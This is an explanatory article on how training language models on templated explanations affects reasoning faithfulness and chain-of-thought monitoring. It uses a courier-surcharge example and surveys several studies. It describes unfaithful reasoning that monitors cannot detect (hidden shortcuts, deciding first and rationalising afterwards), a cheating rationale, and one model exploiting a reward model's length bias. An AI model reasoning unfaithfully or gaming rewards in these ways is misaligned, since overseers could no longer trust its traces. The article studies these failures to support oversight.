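# Training language models on templated explanations: effects on faithfulness and monitoring

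## What is a templated explanation, and what does training on one teach?

A templated explanation is a short piece of reasoning that a computer program writes by inserting the facts of a case into fixed wording. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on templated explanations by showing it a question, the program's explanation and the answer, then adjusting it until it produces similar texts unaided. Programs can write these explanations cheaply, in any quantity and without slips. It is much less clear whether training on them makes a model any better at explaining *itself*. This matters because developers read models' written reasoning to check what the models are doing.

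A *rationale* is any text in a training example that gives reasons or steps for the answer. People, other language models or programs can write rationales, and a *templated explanation* is one written by a program. A *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model itself writes before its answer. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) prefer the neutral term "derivational trace" because, they argue, whether the text is reasoning should be tested, not assumed.

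### A program that explains parcel charges

Imagine a courier that adds a surcharge to heavy parcels. The limit depends on the service, and a short program writes the reason for each charge from this *template*:

The parcel weighs [weight] kg. The limit is [limit] kg. [weight] is [more / not more] than [limit], so the surcharge [applies / does not apply].

The brackets are *slots*, the places whose content changes from one parcel to the next. Everything else stays put.

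| Parcel record | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 7 kg, standard service, sender Brandt | The parcel weighs 7 kg. The limit is 5 kg. 7 is more than 5, so the surcharge applies. |
| 3 kg, standard service, sender Okafor | The parcel weighs 3 kg. The limit is 5 kg. 3 is not more than 5, so the surcharge does not apply. |
| 12 kg, freight service, sender Lindqvist | The parcel weighs 12 kg. The limit is 20 kg. 12 is not more than 20, so the surcharge does not apply. |

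Each of these rationales is *instance-aligned*, meaning its content is true of the parcel it accompanies. If Brandt's explanation accompanied Okafor's record instead, it would still be fluent and its arithmetic would still be right, but it would no longer be instance-aligned.

### Where the training loss goes

The usual way to train on such texts is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that has already learned from a great deal of general text learns to reproduce given texts token by token. Training lowers a number called the loss, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives as a plain sum:

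$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

For the courier, $x$ is the parcel record and $y$ is the explanation, including its verdict. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and all the tokens before it are $y_{<t}$. The model's adjustable numbers are $\theta$, and the training set is $D$. Each term measures how low a probability the model assigned to the correct next token. The term is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was 0.5, and higher if it was lower still. During training, the model always predicts from the *correct* preceding text, not its own output, which matters for the verdict.

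If we count each word of Brandt's explanation as one token and ignore punctuation, the explanation has 19 tokens, 13 of them fixed. The losses below are invented but follow the course one would expect.

| Part of the explanation | Words | Loss before training | Loss after some hundreds of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed words | 13 | 13 × 2.0 = 26.0 | 13 × 0.01 = 0.13 |
| Numbers (7, 5, 7, 5) | 4 | 4 × 2.5 = 10.0 | 4 × 0.10 = 0.40 |
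| Comparison ("more") | 1 | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| Verdict ("applies") | 1 | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| Total | 19 | 41.0 | 1.43 |

The fixed words account for 63% of the loss at the start of training and 9% at the end. By then they teach the model almost nothing, because the gradient on the model's score for the correct word has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already assigns to that word. The gradient is about 0.01 for a fixed word with a loss of 0.01, compared with about 0.45 for "more", which has a loss of 0.60. Most of what is left to learn is in the slots, including the verdict.

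This partly helps the model learn the tariff rather than the phrasing. But when the model has to predict "applies" in the verdict, the correct word "more" is already in its context, and in this template "applies" always follows "more". Learning that one-word association is enough to drive the loss on "applies" to zero. "More" is harder to predict, and the model can use anything in the parcel record to predict it, including the sender's name.

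Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, built a test that sorts tokens in much this way. They took 1% of a training set of tool-use examples, paired each input with another example's output, and fine-tuned a model on the mismatched pairs. Tokens that became easier to predict counted as boilerplate and the rest as reasoning. In the parcel example, "weighs" would count as boilerplate and the first "7" as reasoning. The second "7" and the word "applies" would probably count as boilerplate too, because they can be predicted from earlier words in the same explanation. Ye and colleagues note something similar in their own data, where the line naming a tool copies the sentence above it. Giving the reasoning tokens extra weight, instead of treating all tokens alike, raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average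 score over four benchmarks from 52.5 to 59.3.

The effect can be larger where the boilerplate is long. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, Heimann and Jacob (2026) average the loss over tokens instead of summing it, so every token gets equal weight, however easy it has become to predict. On a set of questions about housing law, citation strings took 81% of that weight and the answers 5%. (The parcel verdict, one word in 19, also gets about 5%.) Giving answers, citations and surrounding prose equal weight improved the model's ability to separate the two possible answers on trained questions from 0.65 to 0.76, where 0.5 is chance.

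When a model is trained on free-form reasoning, loss stays high at the points where the text turns to a new step. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, fine-tuned models on long mathematical traces written by two other models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. With the DeepSeek traces, about 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1 before training and about 75% after it. The tokens that kept a high loss were words like "Perhaps", "Another" and "Now", which begin new steps. A rigid template puts words like "so" in the same place every time, so the model gets no practice in choosing what to do next.

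The same experiment suggests that a low loss is weak evidence of good performance, which matters here because templated text is among the easiest text to fit. Loss reached 0.2 to 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces and stayed around 0.6 on the gpt-oss traces. Yet a Llama model averaged 29.5% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained on the DeepSeek traces, and 50.5% when trained on the gpt-oss traces.

### True of the parcel, not necessarily of the model

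The program that writes the courier's explanations uses no information about the model that will be trained on them. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) describes explanation data as the answer a person would give to "Why does data point x have label y?" Here, that question is about the parcel and the tariff. "7 is more than 5, so the surcharge applies" is true of Brandt's parcel whether or not any model is trained on it.

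When the trained model writes those same words before its own verdict, a reader takes them as an account of how the model got there. If that account is accurate, the model should drop the surcharge for a 4 kg parcel, and changing the sender's name on the label should make no difference. The fine-tuning loss never compares those outputs. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on consistency in language models, criticises the standard objective for scoring each input-output pair alone, because a self-description is faithful only if it matches how the model behaves across many inputs.

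Pres and colleagues concede that a model can still learn the right relations if the training data cover enough cases. This is fair, because if every sender ships both light and heavy parcels, the sender's name doesn't help predict the charge, and training doesn't push the model to rely on it. Such coverage limits which facts the verdict depends on, but it doesn't establish whether the model reaches the verdict *through the written words*. Older results show that explanations and answers can be only loosely connected. Hase and Bansal reviewed models that had learned to write explanations alongside their answers, and found that the models produced coherent explanations without improving on the task.

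### Three models that write the same text

Suppose Brandt sells cast-iron stoves, and in the training records every Brandt parcel is over the limit and no other parcel is. Three quite different models could then reproduce the program's text word for word for every parcel in the data.

The *step-using model* copies the weight and the limit into its explanation, compares them there, and bases its verdict on that written comparison. Real models do something similar. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two Qwen models after each step of a grade-school math problem and asked for the final answer immediately. The answer was almost never available early and built up gradually as the steps accumulated.

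The *decide-first model* compares the weight with the limit internally, from the parcel record, before it writes anything. It then fills in the template to match the verdict it has already reached. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for this pattern in five small models on four yes-or-no tasks. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the last token before the reasoning began, and scored how well it predicted the eventual answer (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The probe scored at least 0.988 on every model for spotting anachronisms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped accuracy most. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, also report early decisions in models built for long reasoning. Before the model had produced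 any reasoning tokens, a probe could sometimes predict whether it would call an external tool.

The *shortcut model* checks for Brandt. It copies the numbers, which is easy, then writes "more" and "applies" for Brandt and the opposite for everyone else. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes an experiment that plants such shortcuts on purpose. A signal agreed with the answer in the training traces. The test problems removed this link, and the model's predictions often followed the signal. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) likewise reports that, on synthetic arithmetic, models skipped steps more often when the prompt contained a shortcut.

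### Validity, faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

People praise or fault a reasoning trace on at least four separate grounds, and the three courier models pull them apart.

An explanation is *valid* if its written steps correctly derive the answer from the problem. All three models write valid explanations for the training parcels because they write the program's explanations. A reader can check validity with the parcel record and a little arithmetic, without access to the model.

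*Faithfulness* is whether the written steps reflect what determined the model's answer. The step-using model is faithful. The shortcut model isn't, because the sender's name determined its answer but appears nowhere in the text. The decide-first model compared 7 with 5, so its explanation gives the right reason, but it would have reached the same verdict without writing anything. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, where the text reflects the decision process, from causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the text. The decide-first model has only explanatory faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring that each step make a difference to the conclusion, that the conclusion depend on the steps, and that the text disclose all the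 critical causes. It also lists sound reasoning but grants that this isn't strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately, which is a good reason to treat validity as a separate property.

*Legibility* is how easily a reader can follow the steps. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model grade it from 0 to 4. They state that this grade does not measure whether the reasoning is correct. They also grade *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to arrive at the same output. All three courier models would get full marks on both scales, because the grader is given the same text each time. Emmons and colleagues deliberately leave faithfulness out of their scores. They test only on difficult problems because the written steps may be an afterthought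 on easy ones, and comparing 7 with 5 is very easy.

*Monitorability* is how well a reader of the trace, human or machine, can predict properties of the model's behaviour. The evaluations in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) measure roughly this by giving a monitor the model's outputs and having it predict specified properties of the model's actions. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a trace can leave out causes and still contain evidence that a monitor can use. They list three ways monitoring can fail: the trace may lack the needed information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may make a mistake.

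Monitorability depends on the property being monitored. A monitor can read the decide-first model's explanation to tell whether the model will add a surcharge, and it will be right every time. But it could have worked that out from the parcel record, and Anwar and colleagues use a measure of information to argue that a trace which adds nothing to the prompt doesn't help a monitor. The shortcut model's explanations for the training parcels, however clear, give a monitor no evidence about whether the model treats some senders differently.

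### What would tell the three models apart

More reading of the same text won't do it. Somebody has to change something, or look inside.

| Observation | Step-using | Decide-first | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a training parcel | correct | correct | correct |
| Verdict on a 3 kg Brandt parcel, limit 5 kg | no surcharge | no surcharge | surcharge |
| Verdict on the 7 kg parcel after a tester overwrites "more" with "not more" | no surcharge | surcharge | surcharge |
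| Verdict fixed before the first written word | no | yes | yes |

The light Brandt parcel exposes the shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning by the same kind of comparison, in which the answer passes with the hint and fails once the hint is removed. But the tester must already suspect the sender to try this. Barez and colleagues class hidden shortcuts as detectable only from inside the model, because the text can be perfectly coherent. That is about right for a shortcut nobody has thought of, but too pessimistic for Brandt, since one light stove part would be enough to reveal it.

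The step-using model and the decide-first model give the right answer for every parcel, so testing them on more parcels can't tell them apart. That requires either editing the written steps, which has its own complications, or probing the model's internal activity. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on activity just before a model names a wrong candidate in the middle of its reasoning. In one Qwen model, the probe recovered the name about to appear 97% of the time and the final answer 22% of the time, where chance was 19%. The effect isn't universal, since the final answer was easier to recover than the upcoming one in a different model on a different task. Still, a probe placed right before "applies" would find the verdict in all three courier models, so it couldn't show which of them had decided first.

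An early probe can also predict the answer before the model has decided it. If every parcel in the test has a 5 kg limit, for example, a probe can predict the surcharge from the weight alone, even if the model hasn't yet compared the weight with the limit. Cox and colleagues therefore also pushed the models' internal activity along the direction their probe had found. The answers often flipped, and the models wrote reasoning to match the new answers, sometimes inventing false premises and sometimes stating true ones that didn't support the conclusion. This result is much better evidence of an early decision than the probe's predictions alone.

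### Two hypotheses about the training

Training on templated explanations could teach a model to use the written steps to reach its verdicts, so that it comes to resemble the step-using model. Or it could teach the model to write the explanation without using it, while still reaching its verdicts as it did before or by whatever new route the data allow. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes between the two corresponding readings of a trace, chain of thought as computation and chain of thought as rationalisation.

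The first hypothesis has a plausible mechanism. A model can store intermediate results in written text, and a template always puts a given result in the same place, right before the word that depends on it. Reading the result from the text is then the easiest way to lower the loss. In support of the second hypothesis, the parcel record contains everything the verdict requires, so the model can lower the loss just as far without using the text. Kambhampati and colleagues also report that models trained on search traces swapped in from other mazes solved mazes about as well as models trained on the correct traces, or better. The swapped traces cannot have taught the models how to derive the path, and Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern may be enough.

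Whether a model uses the written steps probably depends largely on the difficulty of the task. A model that can compare two numbers internally doesn't need the written comparison, but it might need to write out the steps for a tariff with thirty successive adjustments. A model is also likely to use some written steps and not others, and the courier's template could produce a particularly misleading mixture, in which the model writes "more" because the sender is Brandt and then takes "applies" from the written "more". Overwriting "more" would change this model's verdict, just as it would change the step-using model's, so a tester who checked only that last link would call the explanation faithful even though the sender's name determined the word "more".

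## Where do training explanations come from, and how formulaic is each kind?

A program writes the courier's explanations. People, stronger "teacher" models and the model being trained also write rationales. These sources differ in how reliably their explanations are correct and in how much the wording varies. Even people fall into templates when they write hundreds of explanations.

### People

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) contains explanations that crowd workers wrote for about 570,000 pairs of sentences. In each pair, the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Workers saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation that used at least half of those words. In one pair, the premise describes a man leaning over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that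 he is touching a truck. The worker explained that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

Few checks ensured that such explanations were correct. The website rejected copies of either sentence and anything shorter than three tokens. When Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 explanations by hand, they found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis. Other collections contain worse errors. For example, *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts et al., 2020) quotes an entry from CoS-E, a set of explained commonsense questions, that gives "health complications" as the reason for filling a printer with ink.

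The workers wrote 860 explanations each on average, and many settled into stock phrases such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed several dozen of these phrases, flagged every explanation that differed from one by only a few characters, and had the flagged explanations (11% of the total) rewritten. The filter looked for templates with a whole sentence in the slot, so it would probably have missed "just because he is outdoors doesn't mean he is working".

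A classifier that saw only the explanation could name the label 96.83% of the time. This is partly because a good explanation argues for its label, and partly because people use a few recurring frames that often give the label away. The wording otherwise varies considerably. On BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100, one worker's explanation scored only 22.51 against two other workers' explanations of the same sentence pair. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that this variation makes automatic scoring unreliable, so researchers compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

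If an explanation's form reveals its label, that undermines a design that looks faithful by construction. Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation and another to choose the label from the explanation alone. Kumar and Talukdar (2020) object in *NILE* that the first network has to work out the label before it can write an explanation of the right form, and the second then only has to recognise the form. As in the decide-first model, the label is worked out before the explanation is written, though here the process is split across two networks.

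Kumar and Talukdar's own system writes three explanations for every sentence pair, one arguing for each label, and another model reads them and picks the label. That model could still tell from an explanation's form which label it argued for, so they added training examples in which the true explanation had to outscore explanations of the same form from other sentence pairs. In effect, the model had to learn whether an explanation fit its sentence pair. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other biases could remain.

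Narang and colleagues used a simpler method with a single pretrained model, T5. They put the word "explain" before a film review and trained the model to write a label and an explanation, such as "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". The model writes the label first, so the explanation cannot have influenced it.

Developers have mostly stopped putting the answer before the reasoning. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training on reasoning text, reports that writing the reasoning first is now the most widely adopted method. Researchers have also looked for cheaper sources of explanations, because writing out reasons costs considerably more than labelling answers.

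### Programs

Programs can also generate explanations for problems with a known solution method. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering, and report dramatic improvements on tasks from long addition to executing computer programs. For addition, each line of the scratchpad handles one pair of digits and records the carry and the digits of the answer so far.

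Unless the program has a bug, the algorithm guarantees that every line is right, which no other source of explanations can do. The drawback is that the explanations are completely uniform, because every three-digit sum gets the same lines in the same order.

The larger problem is that hand-made templates work only where a general solution is known or somebody can hard-code reasonable rules of thumb, as Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *STaR*. Chen and colleagues describe one attempt to go further, MedReason, which turns paths through a database of linked medical facts into reasoning text. They consider similar methods very hard to design for other fields. MedReason's guarantee is also weaker than the one for addition problems, because every link on a path can be a true fact without the path being the reason for a diagnosis.

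In general-purpose models, free-form reasoning traces have replaced the scratchpad. Program-written steps now appear mainly in research on puzzles, planning and arithmetic, where a solver can supply and check them.

### The model itself

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, removes most of the need for an outside author. Zelikman and colleagues began with a 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, and for commonsense questions only ten worked examples. The loop has four steps:

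1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every training question, with the worked examples in its prompt.
2. The researchers keep the rationales that led to correct answers.
3. For each question it got wrong, the model sees the correct answer as a hint and writes a rationale for it. Zelikman and colleagues call this *rationalization*.
4. They fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and repeat with the improved model.

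On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the resulting model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. On addition, it scored 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a model trained without rationales.

The only check on a rationale is that the answer came out right. Zelikman and colleagues show that the loop, leaving out the hints, approximates reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded outputs more likely. The update is

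$$\nabla J=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)\,\nabla\log p(\hat y_i,\hat r_i\mid x_i)\Big]$$

where $x_i$ is the question, $\hat r_i$ the model's rationale, $\hat y_i$ its answer and $y_i$ the correct answer. The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i=y_i)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The update makes the whole output more likely when the answer is right, including a rationale that reached it by luck or by two errors that cancelled out.

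Rationalization is more troubling for faithfulness. The model is given the answer as a hint and writes reasons for it, and the researchers then remove the hint from the training example. Every such example presents reasons written to fit a known answer as the steps that led to it. These examples may still teach the model something useful about the problem. Zelikman and colleagues found that rationalization often improved accuracy, but they didn't measure its other effects.

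The sampling method affects how much the explanations vary in wording. *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (2022) started from four to six hand-explained questions per task, sampled 1,024 new rationales for each, and kept those with the right answer. The remaining rationales were reasonable and differently worded, and accuracy depended on which ones the researchers put in the prompts. STaR takes only the model's most likely rationale for each question, which presumably yields less variety.

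Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has largely replaced STaR for training large models. It still uses a program to check answers, but it samples and updates the model continuously instead of rebuilding a dataset each round. STaR remains a common baseline, including in *EpiCaR* (2026), which notes that focusing on accuracy in training often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

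### Teacher models

In rationale distillation, a stronger model writes the rationales and a smaller student learns from them. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, showed PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it explain new ones. They then trained T5 students on two tasks at once, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

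where $\lambda$ sets how much the rationale counts. The two tasks are separate runs of the student. For Brandt's parcel, the prefix "label" before the record would call for "applies", and the prefix "rationale" before the same record would call for the explanation.

A student trained on the courier's whole explanation can learn to copy the verdict from the word "more" just before it. Hsieh and colleagues' student has to learn the label from the record, because "more" is not in the text when it gives the label. For the same reason, nothing it writes in the rationale run can affect the label, although the explanation might still describe the decision correctly. This fits Chen and colleagues' report that reasoning and answers disagree more often under this method than when a model writes both in one go.

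The method reduced the amount of training data needed. A 220-million-parameter student trained with rationales on an eighth of e-SNLI beat one trained on all the labels without rationales. On one benchmark, a 770-million-parameter student trained on 80% of the data beat PaLM itself. In 2018, Camburu and colleagues used a similar weighted loss with human explanations and a network that had not been pretrained on general text. Accuracy was almost the same with explanations (83.96%) as without (84.01%). The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the newer method's gains to the teacher's explanations alone.

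Most developers now train the student to write the trace and then the answer in a single sequence. Chen and colleagues report that published tests of the two-task and answer-first methods used models of at most 3 billion parameters. That figure is too low, since Hsieh and colleagues and Narang and colleagues each tested models of up to 11 billion, but both methods do date from a time when models were smaller.

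The usual quality check is *rejection sampling*. The teacher attempts each problem several times, and only traces that end in the correct answer go to the student. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the standard paradigm but point out that the student never sees the problems the teacher can't solve. Even with 64 attempts per problem, their teacher, Qwen3-32B, found no correct solution to about 13% of the hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

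They recover some of these by giving the teacher hints based on the answer, which brings back the trouble with rationalization. Their example of a cheating rationale is "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36". To catch less blatant cases, they score each step $s_t$ with a ratio:

$$R_t=\frac{\text{perplexity of step } s_t}{\text{loss on the correct answer after } s_t+\epsilon}$$

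Perplexity measures how unlikely the step is under the teacher, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For example, an ordinary step with perplexity 2 that leaves a loss of 1.5 on the answer has a ratio of about 1.3. An unexpected step with perplexity 6 that makes the answer almost certain, with a loss of 0.05, has a ratio of about 120. Zhang and colleagues ignore the last two steps, where the answer should appear anyway, and discard the 20% of traces with the highest peak ratios. This catches sudden leaps, but would probably miss a trace in which the teacher worked backwards from the answer one plausible step at a time.

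### What developers publish about their recipes

Several companies have described how they trained open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek's recipe for R1, from 2025, has four stages:

1. *Cold start.* DeepSeek took reasoning traces from an earlier model, R1-Zero, processed and filtered them to make them pleasant to read, and fine-tuned a new model on them.
2. *Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.* The reward covered correct answers and keeping the trace in one language.
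3. *Rejection sampling.* DeepSeek sampled new traces, threw out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, and fine-tuned again.
4. *General reinforcement learning.* The reward model for helpfulness saw only the final reply, while the one for harmlessness saw the trace as well.

Qwen3's training also begins with a cold start on long traces. Its developers at Alibaba removed traces that suggested guesswork, contradicted their own final answer or made no sense. Removing the contradictory traces is a crude check on whether the reasoning leads to the answer. Removing traces that suggest guesswork could backfire, because guesses presented as derivations stay in the data while openly stated guesses are removed.

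Other training recipes shape the reasoning trace in later stages. Moonshot penalised length so heavily when training Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning is at most a paragraph long. MiniMax trained M1's traces against a reward model that turned out to favour longer ones, and had to recalibrate it repeatedly as M1 learned to exploit that bias.

The published accounts omit some details that matter for faithfulness. Alibaba does not specify whether Qwen3's preference training, which rewards replies that people or models judge better, scored the reasoning or only the reply. Nvidia does not specify this for Llama Nemotron either. DeepSeek used a language model to judge some of the outputs in its third stage, but it is unclear whether the judge saw the reasoning. Scoring the reasoning would reward a model for how its reasoning looks.

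All of this narrows the style and makes much of the text predictable, as Li and colleagues' losses on R1's traces showed. The result is still less rigid than the courier's template.

### Measuring rigidity

Template rigidity is how little the wording and order of steps vary across a set of rationales. One simple measure, distinct-2, divides the number of different bigrams (two-word sequences) in the set by the total number of bigrams. Here are the three parcels from the courier's table again, with explanations a clerk might write.

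| Parcel | Clerk's explanation |
|---|---|
| Brandt | At 7 kg this one is over the 5 kg that standard service allows, so the sender pays extra. |
| Okafor | No surcharge here, because standard parcels only cost more once they go above 5 kg and Okafor's comes to just 3 kg. |
| Lindqvist | Lindqvist sent this by freight, where the limit is 20 kg, and 12 kg leaves plenty of room, so we add nothing. |

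The clerk's three explanations contain 60 bigrams, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and so do the program's three. To measure the wording and not the contents of the slots, replace every number with the same symbol. The clerk then has 54 different bigrams and the program 22:

$$\text{clerk: } \tfrac{54}{60}=0.90 \qquad\qquad \text{program: } \tfrac{22}{60}\approx 0.37$$

With the numbers left in, the program's score would rise to 35/60, or 0.58, without its wording being any more varied.

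Distinct-2 also falls as a set grows, so comparisons are fair only between sets of similar size. For a thousand parcels, half of them with a surcharge, the program would write 19,500 bigrams, only 22 of them different, for a score of about 0.001. The clerk would start to repeat phrases too, though much more slowly.

Other measures detect different kinds of repetition. N-gram overlap counts the word sequences that two texts share, and self-BLEU measures how closely each text in a set matches the rest. The compression ratio divides the size of a file by its size after compression, so a more repetitive set has a higher ratio. This ratio detects long repeated passages better than distinct-2 does, including steps that always come in the same order.

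Comparing meanings is the wrong way to measure rigidity, although researchers who study the diversity of model outputs often do it. They convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the distances between the lists. The clerk's and the program's explanations of Brandt's parcel share few phrases, but they would lie close together because they mean nearly the same thing.

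### Do models pick up the pattern?

Models copy the pattern of rationales in their prompts. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge answers to grade-school mathematics problems and explain their judgements. Some prompts contained eight example rationales that pointed out errors in wrong answers. Others had the same wrong and right answers without the rationales, or only the right answers.

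The explanations that models wrote after seeing the rationales had an average bigram similarity to them of 0.152. When models did not see the rationales, similarity was 0.093 if the prompt contained both wrong and right answers, and 0.086 if it contained only right answers. The two lower figures are the overlap to expect just because the explanations are about the same kind of problem.

The example rationales were themselves formulaic, as all eight begin with "The error occurs". GPT-4 wrote them after seeing a few examples from earlier research, and it may have copied the opening from those earlier examples.

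Copying the pattern did little to improve the explanations. Human graders, scoring from 0 to 2, gave them an average of 1.01 when the prompt included example rationales and 0.98 when it included only the wrong and right answers. The models also solved and corrected problems slightly better, on average, without the rationales, and Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the rationales constrained the models too much. Fine-tuning on thousands of uniform rationales should imprint a pattern more firmly, but the similarity scores don't measure that, because these models were only prompted.

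Some evidence about repeated formats in training comes from a different kind of template, the fixed markers that show who is speaking in chat models' training conversations. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of five chat models with and without these markers in the prompt. On a story-completion task, the average distance in meaning between one Llama model's responses was 0.19 with the full chat format and 0.38 with the bare instruction. Responses were also less varied with the full format for most other models and tasks.

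The markers surround the response and don't specify how to reason, so the result doesn't apply directly to rationales. But one follow-up is relevant to writing a few variants of a template to make it less rigid. When Yun and colleagues chose at random among several chat formats, diversity on most tasks stayed close to its level with the single format. They suggest the formats were too alike, since all of them marked speakers and turns in much the same way.

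## Which solver procedures can a model learn from written-out steps?

In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) used nine kinds of puzzle to test whether a model can learn any programmable procedure from the steps a solver program prints. The model learned some of the procedures almost perfectly. On cryptarithms, it learned to write lines that looked like the solver's but often drew the wrong conclusion from them.

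### Nine puzzles and their solvers

The puzzles come from a 2026 competition that the chip maker NVIDIA ran on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. The same small programs generated the 9,500 public problems and the roughly 500 hidden test problems, so accuracy on public problems held back from training estimates the test score well. All competitors started from Nemotron-3-Nano, a model with 30 billion parameters, and could train only an *adapter*, a comparatively small set of weights added to the frozen model. The model had 7,680 tokens to reason and answer, and it couldn't run code.

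Patel worked out how each generator made its puzzles and wrote a Python solver for each type. The solvers wrote out their steps on newly generated problems, and Patel fine-tuned the model on these rationales.

| Puzzle | What the solver has to find | Model before training | Solver | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | nothing, it applies a fixed rule | 0.959 | 1.00 | about 1.00 |
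| Unit conversion | a straight line through two examples | 0.745 | 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Falling objects | one constant | 0.585 | 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Substitution cipher | which letter stands for which, given 77 possible words | 0.306 | 1.00 | about 0.99 |
| Bit puzzles | a rule that turns one 8-bit string into another | 0.080 | 0.989 | 0.678 |
| Equations, operator seen in the examples | what an operator symbol means | 0.287 | 0.951 | 0.83 |
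| Equations, new operator | the same, without evidence | 0.037 | 0.206 | 0.18 |
| Cryptarithms, operator seen in the examples | digits and operators behind symbols | 0.003 | 0.71 | 0.01–0.07 |
| Cryptarithms, new operator | the same, with one operator missing | 0.000 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

The 0.83 for equations comes from only 18 problems, but most of the other figures come from much larger samples. The cryptarithm solver reaches only 0.71, largely because about a quarter of those puzzles have more than one answer that fits the examples. This ambiguity doesn't explain why the model scores so far below the solver.

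### Forward derivation and search

In a cryptarithm, symbols replace digits. A simple example has two equations, AB + AB = BC and B × B = C, where different letters stand for different digits and the operators have their usual meanings.

1. B × B has one digit, so B is at most 3. It can't be 0 or 1, because C would then be the same digit as B.
2. Try B = 3. Then C = 9 and BC = 39. But AB + AB is even and 39 is odd, so drop 3.
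3. Try B = 2. Then C = 4 and BC = 24, so AB = 12, which does end in 2. Keep 2.

The first step is *forward derivation*, in which each line follows from the lines before it. The other two are *search*, in which the solver writes down a guess that the earlier lines don't justify, works out the consequences, and then decides whether to keep it. The solver also has to keep track of which guesses it has already tried.

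The competition's cryptarithms hide the meanings of the operators too, and sometimes the numbers read backwards. With ten digits to assign and three operators that can each have 24 meanings, Patel puts the number of candidates at up to

$$10! \times 24^3 \approx 5 \times 10^{10}$$

A good solver skips nearly all of these, but it still has to guess. When Patel removed the guessing and left only forward derivation, the solver could finish 1 of 659 puzzles.

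Patel concludes that no faithful left-to-right derivation exists for the model to imitate. This is slightly too strong, because a search written out with all its guesses and dead ends is also a faithful left-to-right text. The practical problem is that the model has to carry out the search. When Patel trained models on rationales that narrated the backtracking, the models kept repeating attempts they had already made and ran out of tokens on 64 to 72% of the puzzles.

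### "None matches"

Other rationale designs kept the model within its token limit but led to a different failure. In one transcript, the model was checking whether an operator could mean multiplication. The second number and the result both ended in 4, so the first number had to end in a digit whose product with 4 also ends in 4. The model went through the candidate digits.

| What the model wrote | Is the arithmetic right? | Does it match the target, 4? |
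|---|---|---|
| 3*4 ends 2 | yes | no |
| 5*4 ends 0 | yes | no |
| 6*4 ends 4 | yes | yes |
| 7*4 ends 8 | yes | no |
| 8*4 ends 2 | yes | no |
| 9*4 ends 6 | yes | no |

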